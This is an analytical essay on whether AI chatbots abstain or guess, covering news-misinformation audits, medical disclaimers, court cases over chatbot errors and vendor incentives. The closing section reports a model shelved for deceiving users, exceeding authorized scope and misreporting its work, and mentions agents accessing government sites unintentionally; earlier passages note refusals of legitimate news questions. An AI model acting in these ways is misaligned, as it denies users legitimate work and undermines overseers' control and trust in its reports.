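In a straight line fitted to all ten audits, debunks rose by about 8 points and false claims by about 2 for every 10-point fall in non-responses. Ten audits are too few for a precise estimate, and the rise in false claims could plausibly be as low as zero or as high as 7 points. The models were also improving in other ways over the same year, which probably made debunks more common. Still, the series is much stronger evidence that debunks replaced non-responses than that false claims did.

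Declining still had some value. If the chatbots of August 2025 had still declined 31 percent of prompts, picked at random, they would have repeated false claims 24 percent of the time instead of 35. If that 31 percent had included only prompts they would otherwise have gotten wrong, the rate would have been 4 percent. The non-responses of 2024 were probably closer to random, since chatbots often declined because a topic was sensitive or too recent, regardless of how likely an error was.

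### Ten claims at a time

Each claim accounts for a tenth of the 300 replies, and chatbots that search the web tend to find the same pages, so one unusually convincing hoax can change a whole month's score.

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a rumor spread that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au both advanced the claim, but the airline denied it and the tracking service confirmed that no such flight had entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. If a chatbot had been careful and said it couldn't confirm the story yet, NewsGuard would probably have counted that reply in its "fail rate" too.

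The following month, false claims and non-responses both fell by several points. NewsGuard suggests that July had fewer fast-moving stories, which gave fact-checkers time to publish something for the chatbots to find. If the news alone can cause a change that large, it is hard to conclude much from comparing any two months, including the two in the headline.

A chatbot that declines a malign prompt, such as a request for a propaganda article, is behaving well, although a bare refusal doesn't debunk the claim. The headline rates combine all three kinds of prompt, so some of the drop in non-responses may reflect fewer refusals to write propaganda, which have little to do with admitting ignorance. NewsGuard defends the malign prompts by saying that real propagandists use chatbots this way. Including them is reasonable for a security test, but it makes the rates a poor estimate of what an ordinary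 reader sees.

NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it benefits if they worry about the problem. But it had this incentive in every month of the series, so the incentive can't explain why the figures rose and fell.

### What changed at individual companies

In September 2025, NewsGuard published its August audit, the first to give results for each chatbot. Perplexity, a search-based "answer engine", had worsened the most. According to The Decoder, it debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 47 percent of them a year later. Neither part of NewsGuard's explanation fits Perplexity, because it was already answering every prompt and searching the web in 2024. Yet Perplexity accounts for more than a quarter of the rise in repeated false claims across the ten chatbots.

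Claude repeated false claims 10 percent of the time in both years, and Mistral's chatbot did so 37 percent of the time. By 2025 they too answered everything, so any earlier non-answers must, on balance, have been replaced by debunks.

Google's Gemini is a better example of the trade-off. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that before the British election of July 2024, Gemini often declined election questions that ChatGPT generally answered. Gemini's false-claim rate in NewsGuard's audits later rose from 7 to 17 percent. This is consistent with Google loosening a rule and letting errors through, but with 30 prompts, the increase was only from two false replies to five.

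Other chatbots had rules like Gemini's. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in 2024 developers had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics, as well as questions they didn't "know" the answer to. The fall in non-responses therefore includes both fewer refusals and fewer abstentions, and nobody outside the companies can say how much of it comes from each. Web search probably accounts for much of the drop in abstentions. Better knowledge from training is the least likely cause, since the claims NewsGuard used were new each month.

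The effect of commercial pressure is harder to isolate because it could be behind both likely causes. A company might add search and relax its rules on politics because customers want answers. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, says in the Axios article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that developers optimize for things like speed, user satisfaction and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. He may well be right, but NewsGuard's audits can't test his claim. None of the ten companies responded to NewsGuard's request for comment.

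The rate of false claims did not keep rising. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) found a rate of just over 28 percent across 11 chatbots, close to the November 2024 figure. This audit came before OpenAI promised fewer refusals with GPT-5.3 Instant.

### Compared with searching the web

Someone who gets no answer from a chatbot will often search the web instead, and may find the same false claim there. A false-claim rate counts a non-response as harmless, so it leaves out this risk.

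NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines in an experiment published in August 2026. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, but left out malign prompts. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and NPR collected results from four search engines.

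NPR checked whether each reply opened with an accurate answer or a challenge to the false premise, whether it analyzed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR counted a reply as a debunk if it met all three criteria, a complete failure if it met none, and "muddled" if it met only some. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories.

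NPR compared chatbots with search engines only on complete failures. A page of search results failed completely if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search results on this measure, while the AI summaries that some search engines put above their links failed more often.

Both standards are lenient. One good link is enough to keep a page of search results from failing, even if the reader never clicks on it, and one accurate caveat keeps a chatbot's reply from being a complete failure. Meta AI, for example, treated a fake French magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers as genuine and didn't mention until its sixth paragraph, which some readers may never reach, that it had found no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted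 that they excuse a reply that first repeats the falsehood at length.

Microsoft's Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 queries, and most of those summaries failed to debunk the claim. Google showed one for 27 of the queries and usually got it right. Showing fewer summaries therefore didn't make Bing's reliable. The companies don't explain when a summary appears, so Bing may have left them out for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about the answer.

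Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" replies contained useful context and links. The first point makes the test a weaker guide to everyday use, but it matters less for the comparison, since the chatbots and search engines were given the same questions.

NPR's test shows that an assistant with web access can do better than the links a user would otherwise have read, which counts against the idea that search inevitably makes an assistant that answers worse than one that declines to. The test can't show a change over time, because although the three-quarters figure is higher than the 65 percent in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, NPR tested six chatbots rather than ten and dropped the most hostile third of the prompts.

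NPR's three questions also make it hard for a justified abstention to rate well. A reply that honestly said the evidence was too thin to judge would lack both a direct answer and the correct conclusion, so it would count as muddled at best.

### Refusals in the BBC and EBU tests

All of the claims in NewsGuard's and NPR's tests were false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, used ordinary news questions instead. When a Finnish broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that they hadn't been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station, rather than the planned eight days.

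*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC and EBU, 2025) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked them 30 shared questions and some local ones. The questions came from real audience searches, and 271 journalists judged the replies without knowing which assistant had written them.

The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in an earlier BBC round. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of replies to the shared questions. Problems with sources were the most common, and 20 percent of these replies contained significant inaccuracies.

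The drop in refusals was too small to explain much of the error rate. Even if every question that assistants stopped refusing had received an inaccurate answer, that would account for about 2.5 points of a 20 percent error rate. The BBC and EBU still come close to connecting the two findings when they write that assistants now seem more willing to answer whether or not they can do it well.

In the BBC's own results, by contrast, refusals and significant inaccuracies both fell. In the first round, with answers from December 2024, the assistants refused 13 questions, and 12 of those refusals came from Gemini. In the second round there was one refusal, from Copilot. The share of replies with significant inaccuracies fell from 31 to 25 percent between the two rounds.

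| BBC results only | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies evaluated | 362 | 237 |
| Refusals | 13 | 1 |
| Significant inaccuracies, all assistants | 31% | 25% |
| Significant inaccuracies, Gemini | 46% | 25% |

With samples this small, the overall fall in refusals could be due to chance, though Gemini's fall is less likely to be. Gemini was the only assistant that had initially refused a noticeable number of questions, and it also had the largest gain in accuracy. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy.

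Better models probably explain part of the change, though the BBC could not isolate their effect. The second round also included fewer developing stories, which are the hardest for assistants. The BBC had switched from paid to free versions of three products, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, and this may have hidden progress in those products.

At least some of the remaining refusals came from safety rules. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which patients had accused a doctor of abuse. Copilot replied that the topic was off limits, though NRK considered the case one of the biggest stories in the country. This refusal wasn't an admission of not knowing, and removing such refusals would improve the product.

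The journalists wanted an assistant that could say "we don't know". One BBC reviewer complained that Gemini filled a gap in the evidence with explanation, where a good journalist would have described the limits of what was known. The shared questions show where that was most needed. Leaving aside problems with sources, reviewers found significant faults in 47 percent of replies about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9 percent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The BBC and EBU counted refusals but not admissions of ignorance, so their figures do not show whether such admissions had also become rarer.

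A companion toolkit from the BBC and EBU lists both "refusal to answer legitimate news questions" and "over-confident tone" as faults. A developer could make the overconfidence worse by reducing refusals. The EBU's members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but no repeat seems to have appeared in 2026.

### Medical warnings and accuracy

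Sharma and colleagues found that medical disclaimers had nearly vanished from answers to health questions. Between February and April 2025, they put the same questions to models released from 2022 onward, so a change in questions can't explain the result, whereas different news stories could explain the results of the news audits. Web search probably can't explain the loss of disclaimers either, because the researchers used the developer interface, where models normally answer without searching.

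They also showed models 1,500 medical images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. This time they measured accuracy as well as disclaimers, and the more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers. The correlation was −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. It was strongest for mammograms, at −0.70. For skin photographs and X-rays it was weaker and could be due to chance. The published significance level implies that these figures come from only about 15 models.

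Accuracy tended to rise as warnings fell, at least for images. Sharma and colleagues did not score the answers to the 500 written questions, where warnings fell to 0.97 percent, so the study can't show whether those answers also improved.

Better knowledge doesn't explain the missing warnings well. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o attached a disclaimer to 11.7 percent of its mammogram readings, the August version to 1.7 percent and the November version to none. Its skill at reading mammograms is unlikely to have changed that much in six months. More plausibly, OpenAI changed how it trained the model to respond, perhaps because it wanted friendlier answers or thought the boilerplate useless. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace the decline to particular design changes.

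Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in 2025, still attached a disclaimer to 69 percent of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. Sharma and colleagues report that disclaimers on images fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025, but the simple average of their rates for the four 2025 models is about 10 percent, which casts doubt on the 1.05 percent figure. Disclaimers on images probably fell by about half, and the decline varied greatly between companies. The study's figure for written questions does match the rates for individual models.

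Later studies found far more disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of questions about back pain, found disclaimers in 83 percent of written answers, including every one from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and in 28 percent of images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, found disclaimers in 97 percent of GPT-4o's answers, though Sharma and colleagues had found almost none in later versions of that model.

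Differences in the prompts and in what counts as a disclaimer must explain much of this. Sharma and colleagues, for example, did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. But *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that models almost always answered highly urgent questions with explicit or urgent advice to get medical help. That advice helps a patient with chest pain more than a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor.

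The lost disclaimers may not have told users much. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the models on ten invented eye emergencies. DeepSeek's model was hardly more likely to add a disclaimer in the cases where its answers were more often harmful, so its disclaimers would give a patient little help in deciding which answers to distrust.

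### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a benchmark in 2026 that avoids some of the weaknesses of NewsGuard's. It asks leading models the same questions every day, so new questions can't explain a change in the answers. It also scores five qualities separately. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, one of these, transparency, includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits. The audits by NewsGuard, NPR and the broadcasters have no such score.

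The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October and covers ten weeks and 22 questions, from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules or figures as current. Several gave a single answer to questions on which England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules, without the caveat that the rules differ.

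Unlike the lost medical boilerplate, the caveat missing here is part of the answer. A reader in Scotland who gets the English rule without being told it is English may act on it and lose money. A company that trained its model to sound less hesitant could easily remove such caveats along with the useless ones. Full Fact has no earlier round to compare, so it can't say whether these omissions have become more common.

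Asking the same question every day also exposes overconfidence, without asking the model how sure it is. If a chatbot gives different figures on Sunday and Monday for a fact that hasn't changed, at least one answer is wrong. If it gave both without expressing doubt, it was overconfident at least once. Kalai and colleagues similarly used disagreement between two answers as a signal to abstain. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, though a model that gave the same wrong answer every day would pass this check.

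With more rounds, the benchmark could begin to separate some of the causes that the other audits confuse. A sudden change in one chatbot's answers on the day of an update would suggest that the product was the cause, while a change in all of them on the same day would suggest the news or the web pages they search. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) used this kind of reasoning on a small scale. It asked four chatbots for homeopathic remedies and found that refusals clustered more by date and chatbot than by health complaint, which suggested that companies had changed their systems.

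Matching answers to dates would also make company statements easier to check. When OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's reasoning time in January 2026, it published the date and, unusually, the commercial reason, which was that users preferred faster replies. It did not publish the effect on accuracy, which a daily record from before and after the change could have shown.

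## When a wrong answer costs the company more than no answer

In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, the wrong rule for getting a discount after a death in the family. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. If the chatbot had said it didn't know, Moffatt would probably have phoned Air Canada, and a member of staff would have spent a few minutes answering him.

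According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on Air Canada's site that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied for the discount and didn't get it.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. The link to the correct rule didn't help the airline, because the tribunal found that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never filed them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a well-drafted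 term could protect a company. The decision doesn't mention any warning that the chatbot might be wrong.

The award was C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. The damages equaled the discount Moffatt could probably have received by applying before the flights. The false answer therefore cost Air Canada only about C$161 more than a correct one would have, though it also took up staff time and brought bad publicity.

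Awards of this size are a weak deterrent. Suppose an airline spends C$5 to pass a doubtful question to staff, and each award like Moffatt's costs it an extra C$161. Letting the chatbot guess is then cheaper unless more than about one guess in 32 leads to an award. Moffatt spent months emailing the airline over a few hundred dollars, and most people would have given up.

### The warnings in Walters v. OpenAI

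OpenAI won a case about a more damaging falsehood. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed, according to AEI, an American think tank. But Riehl kept asking, the ABA Journal reported, and ChatGPT eventually invented a summary accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation.

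Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025, Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, says the ruling rested on three independent grounds.

Cason first held that ChatGPT's output wasn't defamatory. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if readers could take it as "describing actual facts", as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, and Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output that way. She also found that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. Walters had also conceded that the falsehood caused no actual damage. Riehl had established within 90 minutes that it was false.

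The warnings mattered most to the first ground. Cason relied on OpenAI's general notices that ChatGPT can be wrong, which also appear in its terms of use, and on what ChatGPT had said about this request. She also took into account that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". Because she considered these facts together, the ruling doesn't show whether the general notices alone would have been enough. Someone who had never seen ChatGPT invent anything, and who got the false summary without the earlier admissions, might have believed it.

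Warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of fault, because Cason counted them among the company's efforts to prevent harm from errors. But OpenAI could have won without them, since Walters had no damages to claim. Gibson Dunn, which defended OpenAI, credits both the company's "meticulous" warnings to users and the red flags in the conversation. Its account is partisan but fits the ruling. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to teach much about when AI companies are liable. He adds that lawsuits of this kind have no future if disclaimers alone defeat liability.

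The ruling creates an odd incentive because ChatGPT's statement that it did not know helped OpenAI in court, even though ChatGPT then answered anyway. If it had stopped after that statement, Walters would have had nothing to sue over.

### Google's overviews in Munich

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making a series of claims about two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". Anyone who did got a summary that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices.

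The summary had apparently confused the publisher with other firms. None of the pages it linked to connected the publisher to those firms, and the first source it listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. The court therefore treated the summary as Google's own statement, so Google could not use the legal protection it has when it merely lists other people's pages.

Google argued that the links let people check the summary and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that someone who makes a false statement is liable for it even if readers could have discovered it was false. The summary made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so people had no reason to check. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to distrust it and read every link. Google's defense is awkward for any company that sells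 quick answers, because telling judges that nobody should rely on the answers makes them harder to sell.

One summary hedged by referring to an "alleged" scam, and another said only that there were "indications" of scams. Neither hedge protected Google, and the order forbids it even to claim that such indications exist. Both hedges expressed suspicion of the publisher, whereas a useful one would have warned that the summary might be confusing two businesses. By the time of the hearing, Google's overviews came close to this by telling readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts.

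German law gives some weight to expressions of doubt. If ordinary readers can see that a conclusion is a supposition, courts generally treat it as an opinion, and opinions get more protection than statements of fact. But an opinion that rests on false facts loses much of this protection. The Munich court gave even less weight to AI-generated opinions, because they come from an algorithm and mainly serve the company's business. By this reasoning, adding "it seems that" to an invented fact wouldn't do much to protect the company.

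The publishers asked the court to order Google to stop, not to award damages, and German courts can grant such an order without proof of fault. Google therefore couldn't win, as OpenAI had, by showing that it had been careful. Each breach of the order could cost Google up to €250,000. The ruling isn't final, and Google has said it will appeal, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. In its response, Google repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

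If the ruling stands, it will give Google a fairly direct reason to abstain. The court held that Google could have compared its summary with the pages it drew on. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, Google hadn't done so even after the publishers complained by letter, email and Google's online form. AVA, the World Bank policy assistant, already abstains when its sources don't support a draft answer. Google could do the same and show only the links, which the court thought were enough for people to navigate the web.

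### General disclaimers and specific doubt

All three are first-instance decisions from different countries under different laws, so they can't settle how courts will treat warnings, but they do suggest that some kinds are safer than others.

| | General warning | Doubt about the particular answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | None mentioned | None, only a link to the correct rule | Airline paid |
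| Walters v. OpenAI | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, before the false answer | OpenAI won |
| Munich publishers v. Google | None in the summary's text | Only suspicion of the publisher | Google lost, appeal planned |

The Georgia court counted both kinds of warning together in the company's favor. The Munich court did not accept the public's general awareness that AI makes mistakes as a defense for Google, and it counted the lack of any warning in the text against the company. Stating doubt about a specific claim right next to that claim is therefore probably the safer defense, although neither court tested it alone.

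The general disclaimer is much cheaper for the company, however, because one line under the chat box gives it some protection without reducing the answer rate. If other courts follow Cason and give such notices a lot of weight, AI companies will have little legal reason to train their models to abstain. If they follow the Munich ruling, the reason will be much stronger, but mainly for damaging claims about identifiable people and businesses. Most hallucinations are not claims like that. Inventing the capacity of an elevator or the year of a treaty doesn't defame anyone, and a user who wanted compensation would have to show, as Moffatt did, that they relied on the answer and lost money.

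### Who pays for invented citations

When a professional relies on a false answer, courts have mostly punished the professional. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI was not a party to the case and paid none of the fine.

Many similar cases have followed. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court cases worldwide in which someone relied on material invented by AI grew from about 120 cases in May 2025 to more than 500 that November. Part of the growth must come from judges and opposing lawyers learning what to look for. Many of the people who filed the false material had no lawyer. Still, the burden fell on the filers, their clients, and the opponents and judges who had to search for cases that didn't exist. The companies that made the chatbots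 lost money only if a user canceled a subscription.

Lawyers have good reason to want an assistant that abstains when it is unsure. Suppose a correct citation saves a lawyer $50 of research time, while a false one that reaches the judge costs $5,000. If the lawyer files whatever the assistant supplies, an error costs 100 times what a right answer saves, so the assistant should give a citation only when its confidence exceeds 100/101, or about 99 percent. If the lawyer instead spends $20 checking each citation and catches 98 percent of the false ones, a correct citation is worth $30, a false one costs $120 on average, and the threshold drops to 80 percent.

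A lawyer who checks an assistant's answers can tolerate more guessing than one who doesn't. When answers are easy to check, as citations are, professionals may therefore be less insistent that an assistant say when it doesn't know. They are probably more insistent when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, as it does when reading a long contract for a missing clause.

The idea that professionals will pay more for an assistant that abstains is still mostly an inference. The best evidence comes from the AVA trial, where most of the users interviewed welcomed abstentions, but those users weren't choosing what to buy. Artificial Analysis presumably thinks some buyers care, since it added AA-Omniscience to its main ranking. Neither example shows a law firm, hospital or bank choosing a more expensive product because it says "I don't know" more often.

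### Who notices, who pays and who can leave

The incentives do differ between a chatbot for the general public and a tool for professionals.

| | Consumer assistant | Professional product |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices an error | Often nobody, since users ask about what they don't know | A trained user, or later an opponent, judge or auditor |
| Who pays for it | The user, or the person the answer is about | The professional and the client, and the vendor if the contract says so |
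| How easily the customer can switch | In seconds, often for free | Slowly, because of contracts, training and links to internal documents |

Vendors of professional products have more reason to let an assistant say it doesn't know. A lawyer is more likely than a casual user to discover that a case the assistant cited doesn't exist, and has more to lose if nobody discovers it in time. Even so, a wrong answer usually hurts the vendor only indirectly, when a customer complains or leaves.

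The effect of customers switching is harder to judge. Xing's prediction that consumers would abandon an assistant that often abstained depends on their being able to move easily to a rival. A law firm in the middle of a contract can't leave over one irritating "I don't know", which gives its vendor room to be cautious. But the contract also protects a vendor whose product guesses, because the firm can't leave quickly over one invented legal case either.

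Before buying an assistant, a firm can find out which products guess by testing them on questions it already knows the answers to and on some that have no good answer. If it only counts how many questions each one answered, it will probably buy the one that guesses most.

Customer service bots fall between the two. A business picks the bot, but its customers receive the false answers and may never notice the errors. Moffatt's case moved part of the cost back to the business but none to a vendor. A vendor paid per resolution might even have earned a fee for the same conversation. A business in Air Canada's position would have to recover its loss through its contract with the vendor, and one that expected many such claims would have a reason to negotiate terms that allow this.

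### The release OpenAI gave up

A company can also avoid the cost of a bad model by not releasing it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized and for how it reported its work to them, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

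The reported faults were serious for an agent. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its original task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in tests of both authorized scope and reporting.

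This case is only partly about abstention. IANS points out that the concern went beyond wrong answers. Nobody has reported that GPT-6.1 Astra guessed more at factual questions, and it may have been quite good at saying "I don't know" in a chat. But checking back before exceeding a task is similar to asking a clarifying question, and an agent that reports its work accurately will admit what it failed to do. OpenAI was willing to give up a launch date over lapses in these kinds of honesty, at least when the model also tended to overstep.

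The decision contrasts with OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, which the company had not tested for flattery. By September 2026 it had tests for deception and overstepping, and it acted on bad results before the public saw the model. Requiring new models to reach a set score on a formal test of guessing might restrain ChatGPT in the same way.

OpenAI gave safety reasons, not financial ones, but it also had a reputation to protect. According to IANS, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents accessed American and Australian government websites in ways the company had not intended, though nothing links GPT-6.1 Astra to those incidents. After that, another agent that overstepped and then misreported what it had done could have scared off the business customers OpenAI wanted.

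The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so customers still had a new model to use, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November. OpenAI released that model despite its lapses in reporting obstacles, so the company evidently accepts some decline in honest reporting. It hasn't published how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was, so outsiders can't tell how large a decline would stop a release.
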